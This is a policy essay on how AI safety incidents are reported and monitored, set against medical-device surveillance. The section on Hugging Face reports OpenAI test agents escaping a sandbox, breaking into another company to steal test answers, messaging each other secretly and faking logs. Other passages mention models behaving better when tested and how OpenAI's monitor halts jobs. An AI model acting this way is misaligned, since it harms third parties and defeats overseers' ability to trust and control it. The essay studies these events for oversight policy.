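In the United States, states have acted first. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

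| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or infrastructure | National authority | No routine publication of reports |
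| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents, which under the Code include serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | AI Office | No routine publication of reports |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | An annual summary from January 2027 |
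| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report |

The American definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model, and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. The third is a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

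A disaster that kills 50 people will probably be in the news well before a 15-day deadline passes, so the state would learn little from a report. American device law has a lower threshold for reporting, since it also covers dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody.

The reports can be very short. California's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The list omits the model's version and number of users, so officials could not use the required facts to calculate an incident rate or tell whether two incidents involved the same release.

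Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same portal.

It is unclear how many incident reports developers have filed. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary for lawmakers as due on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Office does not appear to have published a count either. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer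 protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Even a published count of zero would not show whether developers were complying, because the reporting threshold is so high that the state might receive no reports even if every developer obeyed the law.

SB 53 also gives outsiders more information by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. The state attorney general can seek penalties if developers break the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with its safety report on a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI said this was a misreading but called its own wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was possible only because both documents were public. But developers write the frameworks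 they are judged by, and vague wording makes a breach harder to prove.

The case for this light approach is that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that regulating early may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government the means to check them, which is meant to produce evidence for later rules. This makes sense if the evidence reaches the state.

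### A cyberattack that no one had to report

The most revealing test of SB 53 so far involved models OpenAI was testing internally, including an unreleased one. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI had been measuring how well the agents could hack. It had confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI took several more days to trace it to its own tests. Hugging Face noticed first because it was monitoring its own servers, but people who take bad advice from a chatbot at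 home have no such monitoring.

Three of the four reporting categories did not apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so Arnold and Llerena examined each condition of the fourth in July.

The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, though it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide their actions. The attack on a real company also arguably fell outside the test, which OpenAI had designed to measure hacking in a closed environment. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the law applied. They object that these laws require a report only after someone has established that a model was deceptive and dangerous, when officials often need the report to work that out.

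On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Late that month, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The state had given its view before the strongest public evidence of deception came out.

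An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have covered the attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes so, though he has an obvious interest in saying this. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also lists Google among the companies with recent incidents. The public learned about the OpenAI attack because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

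California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company soon afterwards (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the state sued, arguing that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The legal action may well be justified. But if disclosure is voluntary, a company whose agents break into a less watchful victim could reasonably decide that saying nothing is safer.

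European rules might treat a similar attack differently. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody dies. Ansari cites legal research finding that the Act also applies, with narrow exceptions, to models that a company uses only internally, but notes that nobody has worked out the details.

### Incident databases built from news stories

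Outsiders who want to count AI incidents rely mainly on journalists. The nonprofit AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but its editors build most entries from press reports. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles from around the world.

Journalists sometimes find incidents that companies haven't disclosed. In September 2026, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Without that reporting, neither database would have had much chance of recording it.

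Newspapers cover unusual or dramatic events, such as an AI agent hijacking a website. If a chatbot persuades 5,000 people to stop taking a medicine too early, journalists probably won't hear about it unless someone becomes seriously ill and the family discovers the conversation. A database built from news will therefore contain many unusual failures and few ordinary ones, even if the ordinary ones hurt more people.

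The number of entries also depends on how interested journalists are in AI. A famous case could produce a surge of entries, as the Philips recall did in MAUDE. If newspapers assigned twice as many reporters to AI, recorded incidents could rise even while the systems were getting safer. The databases are still useful for showing what can go wrong, much as a few detailed injury reports exposed the blocked breathing tube.

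### Outside review on the developer's terms

Some outsiders see a developer's private evidence. METR, a nonprofit, tests advanced AI models and reviews companies' risk reports. It published at least three reviews of Anthropic's models or risk reports in autumn 2026, each under somewhat different rules.

| Published | What METR reviewed | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
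| 1 September | How well an unreleased model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could do AI research | To review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October | The risk report's section on models acting against their developer's intentions | To veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
| 5 November | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | To redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence |

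METR (2026) carried out the September review without payment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, but also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal report.

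The November review went much further. It is the best recent example of what an outside reviewer can and can't establish about a leading developer, though it did not examine harm to users. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is rough, and METR said that 1.3 times or three times the old rate would not have surprised it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

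Readers could not check how METR reached this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help other developers speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive.

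This reason is plausible, because someone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly would not want to publish instructions for speeding it up. But Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to hide the same details, and a reader can't tell which redactions serve which purpose. The public was left with a headline number, which AP (2026) reported as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That sounds broader and more certain than what METR had found.

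One important protection was that METR could say where Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. Readers of MAUDE had no such warning about the missing stapler reports.

A companion review shows why outside access matters. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, for which "less than 2" is accurate but not very informative.

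METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

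METR has been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the same section in Anthropic's February report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about risk. TÜV Rheinland, by contrast, approved PIP's quality system at every audit. Still, even an evaluator that takes no fee risks losing access if it offends a developer.

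OpenAI set tighter limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it had responded. Under similar terms, an FDA inspector at Philips could have described the crumbling foam in detail but could not have asked when managers first knew about it.

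### Federal commitments and demands for documents

The federal government has mostly asked companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump. Six of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

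Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have auditors. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as PIP did when it chose TÜV. Whether this matters will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand information without a company's permission. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony later that month from Anthropic executives and, according to the agency, from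 people at other AI companies.

The FTC could therefore obtain the kind of internal records that showed how long Philips had known about the problem with its foam. But its investigation concerns unfair or deceptive business practices, and an incident could be dangerous without breaking consumer protection law. The agency may also never publish what it finds. The FTC will learn only about the incidents it asks about, whereas a registry would keep recording new ones.

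### Who can switch a model off

A developer can quickly withdraw a model that people use through its servers, but forcing an unwilling developer to do so is harder. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. It can also demand documents and run its own tests on a model, though all these powers are only a few months old.

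California has no specific power to order an emergency shutdown. On 18 November the state published recommendations to create that power, widen incident reporting and require independent oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They are not yet law. Bills before Congress would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, but none had passed by early December. After a developer releases an open-weight model, neither the developer nor any government can reliably stop people from using copies of it.

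### How the arrangements compare

The device cases failed in different places, and general-purpose AI shares some of the weak points of each.

| Case | Who decided what counted as a reportable harm | Who held the denominator | Who could verify | Who could stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips breathing machines | Philips, complaint by complaint | Philips, from sales | FDA inspectors | Philips; FDA by ordering a recall |
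| Surgical staplers | Manufacturers, under FDA's rules and exemptions | No one published it | FDA, which had the hidden reports | Manufacturers, hospitals and FDA |
| Pelvic mesh in England | Individual surgeons, in practice | No one | No one, without a registry | The government, which paused its use for incontinence in 2018 |
| DePuy ASR hip | Joint registries, by counting revisions | Joint registries | Registries and regulators | DePuy and regulators |
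| PIP breast implants | PIP and clinicians | PIP, from sales; the French regulator had national figures | TÜV and French inspectors | TÜV, by withdrawing its certificate, and regulators |
| General-purpose AI, December 2026 | The developer, applying narrow legal definitions | The developer or host; no one for open-weight models | Reviewers the developer admits; the EU's AI Office; investigators with subpoenas | The developer; the European Commission within the EU; no one for open-weight copies |

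Philips is the closest match, because an AI developer also holds the complaints and decides first whether to pass them on. In some ways, AI developers have even more discretion. The test Philips had to apply covered any device that "may have" contributed to a serious injury, while the American state laws often don't cover a chatbot that contributes to one person's injury.

AI developers could avoid the mesh failure most easily. A developer that hosts its own model already has the kind of records England lacked, showing who used the product and which version. It would still need to let someone else compare those records.

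The ASR hip was the best monitored product in the table, yet DePuy kept selling it for almost three years after Australia's registry warned the regulator. But the registry could name the hip as an outlier and publish its revision rate without DePuy's permission. No outside body has the data to do the same for a chatbot. METR's work with Anthropic came closest, but METR had to leave out most of its best evidence.

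## Where does the comparison between devices and AI break down?

A joint registry is useful for judging hip implants only because staff fill in a record at every operation. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers gets similar records automatically, because it meters each request for billing. Ansari lists this metering among the techniques already in commercial use.

### What a developer's logs make easier

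Logs also make it easier to compare versions. Each request goes to a known version of the model, so the developer can avoid the problem of a brand name hiding a faulty product, as happened with a knee implant. The developer can also give a new version to a random half of its users for a week while the rest keep the old one, which largely avoids the matching that the Mynx researchers needed.

A developer can also detect a problem sooner than a joint registry, which often needs years to collect enough operations. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day, and an update doubles the rate of some error from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The developer would see about 2,000 errors on the first day instead of the usual 1,000, and chance alone would rarely move the usual count by more than about 60. But the logs contain evidence only of errors that show up in the text of a conversation,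 not of harm that happens afterwards.

### Switching off a model

Removing an ASR hip meant another operation, but a developer that hosts its own model can simply stop running it.

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks jobs on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software checks whether it still has permission, and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software uses a temporary copy of the permissions, which can be slightly out of date. If Control Room breaks down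 or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again.

Control Room covers research jobs, not the public ChatGPT service. OpenAI says it already has other ways to take public models down.

The 35 seconds also start only after the decision to stop the job. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got onto the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. In Australia, 27 months passed between the registry's warning about the ASR resurfacing hip and the hip's withdrawal, and an instant off switch would have saved almost none of that time.

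Some of these decisions can be automatic. OpenAI's system now pauses a research job if the model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Software can detect a clear event like that, but not advice that is slightly too reassuring about chest pain. Someone has to weigh the evidence and perhaps withdraw a product that millions of people use, and at OpenAI that person is an employee. The company also decides which incidents to disclose. Employees can suggest an incident for publication, and any disagreement goes to the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

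Switching off a model doesn't remove what it has produced. If a coding model has been writing programs with a security flaw, its developer can withdraw the model in minutes, but the flawed programs stay in use. Customers would have to find and repair them, probably without any record of which parts the model wrote.

### What makes AI harder to monitor

A hip implant has one function, so surgeons can agree on what counts as failure and registries can calculate a normal failure rate. But nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for foreseeing misuse are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its prompt and connected tools. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

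An AI system without an agreed use has no agreed rate of harm to compare its actual rate with. One bad answer in 10,000 might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses. A regulator could set expected rates for a few risky uses, such as questions about medicines, but would still have no benchmark for the rest.

Frequent updates make slow harms harder to detect. The cumulative sum test can take three years to flag a hip implant that fails at 1.5 times the normal rate, but developers often replace an AI model within months. If a chatbot gradually makes some users more isolated, the version responsible may be replaced before anyone has seen enough cases to notice.

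The same model version can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. For example, Ansari notes that Google's cloud service runs its own filter for suspected child abuse material on images sent to Anthropic's models, in addition to Anthropic's safeguards. An incident report would therefore need to name the host as well as the model.

AI can also harm people who never used it. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not using them. Someone whose face appears in a fake video may not know which model made it. For these harms, the number of users is the wrong denominator because it doesn't show how many people were at risk.

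Privacy is a bigger obstacle to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring implants. A basic implant record needs only a few facts about an operation, but a conversation with a chatbot can contain anything. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance, and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement. Deleting the logs protects users but also destroys evidence. For certain models, Google's cloud service logs prompts and responses for 60 days. If the host then deletes them, a doctor who first suspects a chatbot's advice after three months will be too late to check the logs.

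A model may also behave better when it detects that someone is testing it, so good test results are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model cannot log how a downloaded copy is used or withdraw it, as it could if it hosted the model. The copy is harder to recall than an implant, because a hospital with good records can at least call its patients back.

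Companies that host open-weight models for customers can keep logs. But Ansari points out that licences and identity checks become ineffective when a model runs on a private machine. The remaining option is to control the chips that run the model. That might help against a few very dangerous uses, but it would be poorly suited to dealing with bad medical advice.

Open-weight models have one advantage for outside investigators. Anyone can test them without the developer's permission, and the version that caused a problem remains available. The developer of a hosted model can retire the version an investigator wants to examine.

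### Could anyone measure the harm from bad advice?

Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells people that they can stop taking their blood thinners, which many patients need to prevent strokes. A registry would compare the number of strokes observed with the number expected, but most of the figures needed for that comparison are missing for a chatbot.

| What the test needs | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
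| Number of users who asked about stopping | Known to the developer, roughly | Software can sort conversations by subject, with some errors |
| Share of answers that were harmful | Could be estimated | Doctors could grade a random sample |
| Share of users who followed the bad advice | Guessed | Few users report back |
| Strokes expected without the advice | Guessed | Medical studies cover patients in general, not those who ask a chatbot about stopping |
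| Strokes among users who got the bad advice | Nobody collects it | Hospitals record strokes and developers hold conversations, but nobody routinely links the two |

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose 100,000 people ask the question each month and 2% of them, or 2,000, get the harmful answer. A quarter of those follow it, and stopping the drug adds one percentage point to a person's three-month risk of stroke. The bad advice then causes five strokes among each month's users. If only 5% follow it, it causes one, and if half do, it causes ten. A developer who knew exactly how many people had asked might still not know which of these totals was right.

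Suppose an analyst could link the conversations to hospital records. If 0.5% of these people would have had a stroke anyway, the analyst would expect 500 strokes among all 100,000 and find 505. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

The analyst would do better to look only at the 2,000 people who got the harmful answer. Among them, the analyst would expect 10 strokes and see 15. Chance would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time, so this is suspicious but not conclusive. After a year at the same rate, the analyst would expect 120 strokes and see 180, which chance could not plausibly explain. But by then the developer might have replaced the model several times.

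Users who asked the same question and got a sound answer would make a good comparison group, and the developer's logs could identify them. The comparison would be imperfect because someone who already wants to stop may phrase the question in a way that makes a yes more likely, and might have stopped whatever the answer.

It is also unclear what the chatbot should be compared with. Registries compare hip implants with other hip implants. Without a chatbot, these users might have asked a doctor, searched the web or stopped taking their tablets. If the chatbot persuades 1,000 people a month to keep taking tablets they would otherwise have given up, it prevents ten strokes while causing five. Its developer could truthfully say that it does more good than harm, but would still have a serious fault to fix.

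### Lessons from drugs, aviation and finance

AI monitoring could also be modelled on the monitoring of drugs, aviation or financial transactions, but Ansari concludes that none of these fits AI completely.

Drug monitoring is the most similar to device surveillance. Like a chatbot, a drug may have several uses, and patients may combine it with other products. Ansari recommends two features of drug monitoring. It examines the product as people use it, not as the regulator approved it. The regulator can also run the reporting system itself, which helps when a company would rather hide a problem. Like device reports, voluntary drug reports don't show how many people used the product, but researchers can estimate this from American insurance claims, which identify the drug. This method doesn't work for chatbots because insurance claims don't show which one a patient consulted.

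Aviation is a better model for investigating serious incidents. Chatzipanagiotis, whose work Ansari discusses, argues that the EU's AI incident rules should follow aviation in separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Having a separate investigator matters because a regulator that approved a product may be reluctant to find that the approval was a mistake.

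An independent investigator could have examined how well OpenAI's safeguards worked during the Hugging Face attack, a question METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. Separating reporting from liability is harder to justify because, although it would encourage companies to report incidents, victims should still be able to claim compensation. One compromise would be to bar the report as evidence in court but let victims sue using other evidence.

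The aviation model also needs an obvious event to investigate, such as a plane crash. It would miss harm that nobody notices, like five extra strokes spread across a country.

Financial monitoring is designed to catch people who intend to break the law. Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. Ansari thinks this system is the closest of the three to AI in structure, because both involve huge numbers of small transactions passing through a limited number of companies. Officials adjust the reporting thresholds over time, which would be useful for products that change as quickly as AI models.

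More than 200 jurisdictions take part in the financial system's rules, which makes it harder to escape them by moving money abroad. AI monitoring would need similar cooperation, since a user, the company they query, and the computers running its model can all be in different countries.

This kind of monitoring would miss the harm in the stroke example, because a patient asking about blood thinners is not doing anything suspicious. A company that feared fines would also have a reason to report every doubtful conversation. Regulators could then receive more reports than they could read, many of them about the private lives of innocent people.

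### The burden on small developers

A common objection to device-style rules is that they would favour large companies, because many of the costs are fixed. If a surveillance plan, staff and regular reports cost $500,000 a year, they would take half the revenue of a company that earns $1 million but only 0.1% for one that earns $500 million. Some small companies would give up, leaving the market to the largest developers.

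Europe's device rules show that strict regulation can be slow. Mei and Sag (2025) report in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that European approval typically takes up to 18 months, compared with three to six months through the faster American routes. They also describe European surveillance after sale as more extensive, but don't claim either system is better overall.

However, those figures measure the wait before sale, and a duty to monitor a product afterwards need not delay its release. Stricter rules can also benefit patients. Mei and Sag describe how the contraceptive implant Essure left the European market in 2017 after its manufacturer, Bayer, could not renew its certificate. It stayed on sale in the United States, with a warning and restrictions, until Bayer withdrew it in 2018.

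Lawmakers can also exempt small developers from most of the duties. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. Lawmakers could also put duties on the developers of the underlying models before directly regulating the smaller companies that build on them, an approach Ansari attributes to Williams and colleagues. This would save small companies from duplicating work, since whoever hosts the model already counts the requests.

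A complete exemption for small companies would go too far. Three people could build a companion app for lonely teenagers on another company's model and attract five million users. The developer of the underlying model might see every message without knowing that children had written them. Increasing duties with the number of users and the seriousness of the use would make more sense. The companion app's makers would then have to record its model versions and report serious complaints, while a small company with a recipe assistant would have very little to do.

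## Which structural changes would make monitoring of deployed AI credible?

AI developers already collect much of the kind of evidence that device regulators lacked. The reforms below would let people outside these companies see that evidence and require someone to act on it. No country has tried all of them on general-purpose AI, so the case for them rests mainly on what went wrong with devices, with some support from experience in vaccines, banking and social media.

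### Let someone else decide what counts as a harm

The Philips case shows that a legal definition of harm isn't enough if the company's own staff decide which complaints meet it. It is one of the best-documented failures of medical device surveillance because reporters and inspectors eventually saw the complaints Philips had withheld.

An AI regulator could replace most of that judgement with a list of observable events. Developers would have to report any case in which an agent entered someone's computer system without permission, even if it did no damage. They would also have to report any claim by a user or relative that a person had died or needed hospital treatment after following a model's advice. Staff could add that they doubted the connection, but they couldn't close the complaint for that reason.

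The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of three major bills in Congress on the most advanced AI models, goes part of the way toward credible monitoring. Its July text treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's law requires a death or injury. This broader rule might have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, though the bill's definitions don't include "loss of control".

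For harm to the public, the July text requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. A chatbot whose bad advice caused five strokes a month would injure 60 people in a year without meeting either condition.

A lower reporting threshold would produce many more reports. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. If developers filed 50,000 reports a year and an official spent half an hour on each, the regulator would need about 14 full-time readers. The regulator could afford that, but developers could reasonably object to writing thousands of reports about trivial events.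 They could instead report serious events individually and minor ones as quarterly counts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and treats near misses, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices, so a regulator does not have to use one rule for everything.

A company could evade the duty by making complaints hard to submit or by not reading them. To check, the regulator could send 50 invented complaints through the ordinary channels. If the company dropped one in ten, about five would not reach the regulator.

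### Collect reports directly from users

Women with mesh complications knew about their pain long before people in the health system did. But the evidence from medical devices on direct reporting by patients is mixed, because relatively few of the mesh patients surveyed in 2024 knew about Britain's Yellow Card scheme. A reporting system helps only if people can find it and someone studies their reports.

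*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it to an administrator, who would combine the reports over time to look for patterns. Certain patterns would then lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to the previous version. The researchers knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

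Dai and colleagues describe a case in which informal reporting by users worked. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained on Twitter that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives developing "spiritual delusions" after long conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI took no comparable public action. That problem was harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect the responses also differed because Twitter's likes and reposts showed how many people shared the first complaint.

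Analyzing the reports together seems essential. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must answer it. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analyzing those complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. By contrast, officials search the US vaccine database, VAERS, for side effects that people report unusually often. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the raised risk was mainly in younger men.

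Analysts can partly correct for uneven reporting. The number of reports per conversation equals the rate of harm multiplied by the share of harms that people report. If a new version of a model draws six times as many reports per conversation as the old one, and its users are at most twice as likely to report a given harm, then it causes harm at least three times as often. In earlier work, Dai and colleagues used this kind of assumption to look for groups that a system treats unfairly. Their test checks the reports repeatedly as they arrive while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

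A developer that runs the reporting system can see the full conversation and fix the model, but it can also ignore the reports. A charity or government agency would be more independent but would know little beyond what people sent. The best arrangement is probably a button inside the product that sends each report to both the developer and the regulator. Users would have to agree before it sent a transcript.

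A rival company or an angry online group could seriously weaken a reporting system by submitting thousands of false reports. The regulator could limit reports per account and check a random sample against the developer's logs. A permanent system would also need public money or a levy to keep running. Dai and colleagues note that foundations fund many outside audits, which often stop when the grant ends.

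### File usage counts and version numbers

Reports about staplers and glucose meters did not include how many had been used, so researchers could not calculate failure rates from them. The evidence for collecting this number is strong, because researchers detected the problems with Mynx and the ASR hip by counting everyone who received them.

Each quarter, an AI developer could give the regulator the number of users and conversations for each version of its model, broken down by country and broad subject. Developers already count requests, so most of the extra work would be sorting conversations by subject. Companies would probably say the figures were commercially sensitive, so the regulator could publish rounded totals and keep the exact ones confidential.

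A developer could also make its rate of harm look much lower by counting each message as a "use" instead of each conversation. The regulator should therefore define what counts as a use and compare the developer's figures with those of the company hosting the model. Ansari discusses a proposal by Heim and colleagues for cloud companies to act as record-keepers and verifiers, much as NuSil's delivery records could have exposed PIP.

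Every incident report also needs a version code, for the same reason that a hip registry needs to record the exact implant. The code would have to change whenever the developer altered the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters. Version codes take little effort to add, but a developer could change a model without updating the version code. An auditor could catch this by comparing the codes with the developer's internal release records.

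### Publish the reports, including the exemptions

The stapler case is good evidence that hiding reports leaves surgeons uninformed, but weaker evidence that publishing them would have protected patients. Publication would have helped only if surgeons and hospital buyers had acted on what they read. That seems likely, but nobody can test it now.

A public AI database could list each serious incident with the version code, the number of uses and the developer's response. If the regulator let a company report in bulk, the database should name the company, explain the exemption and give the number of people harmed. An exemption could expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it publicly.

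The regulator shouldn't publish some details immediately. A report explaining how an agent broke into a hospital's computers could help someone else do it, so the regulator might withhold it until engineers had fixed the flaw. Personal conversations should stay out of the database altogether. Developers will also worry that journalists will compare raw report counts and punish the company that reports most honestly. Publishing usage figures beside the counts would help, though some journalists will still ignore them.

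Companies could avoid publication by calling everything a trade secret. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would address this by letting officials set standards for justifying redactions. It would also let state attorneys general opt in to receiving certain reports, so a federal agency would not be the only government body that saw them.

### Give researchers access without giving them everyone's chats

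The Mynx study is good evidence for letting independent researchers analyse the data, but a heart registry contains much less private information than a chatbot's logs.

For many questions, researchers don't need to read conversations. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, an Anthropic system that automatically groups similar chats and has Claude label each group. An outside researcher could submit an approved question, such as how often the model discussed stopping a prescription, and receive only totals. The system could omit any group with fewer than, say, 20 people.

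Measuring injuries would mean linking conversations to hospital records. The developer and the hospitals could each turn a patient's phone number into a code using the same secret key. A separate organisation would match the codes without needing names or transcripts. Researchers would then work with the matched data on a secure computer from which they could export only statistics.

Many people wouldn't want anyone to connect their chats with their medical records, and the linked data could leak. Asking for consent would address much of this objection, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would make the results less reliable. A developer could also obstruct researchers by approving requests slowly or deleting the relevant logs, so the law would need to set deadlines for handling requests and require developers to keep a random sample of conversations for a minimum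 period.

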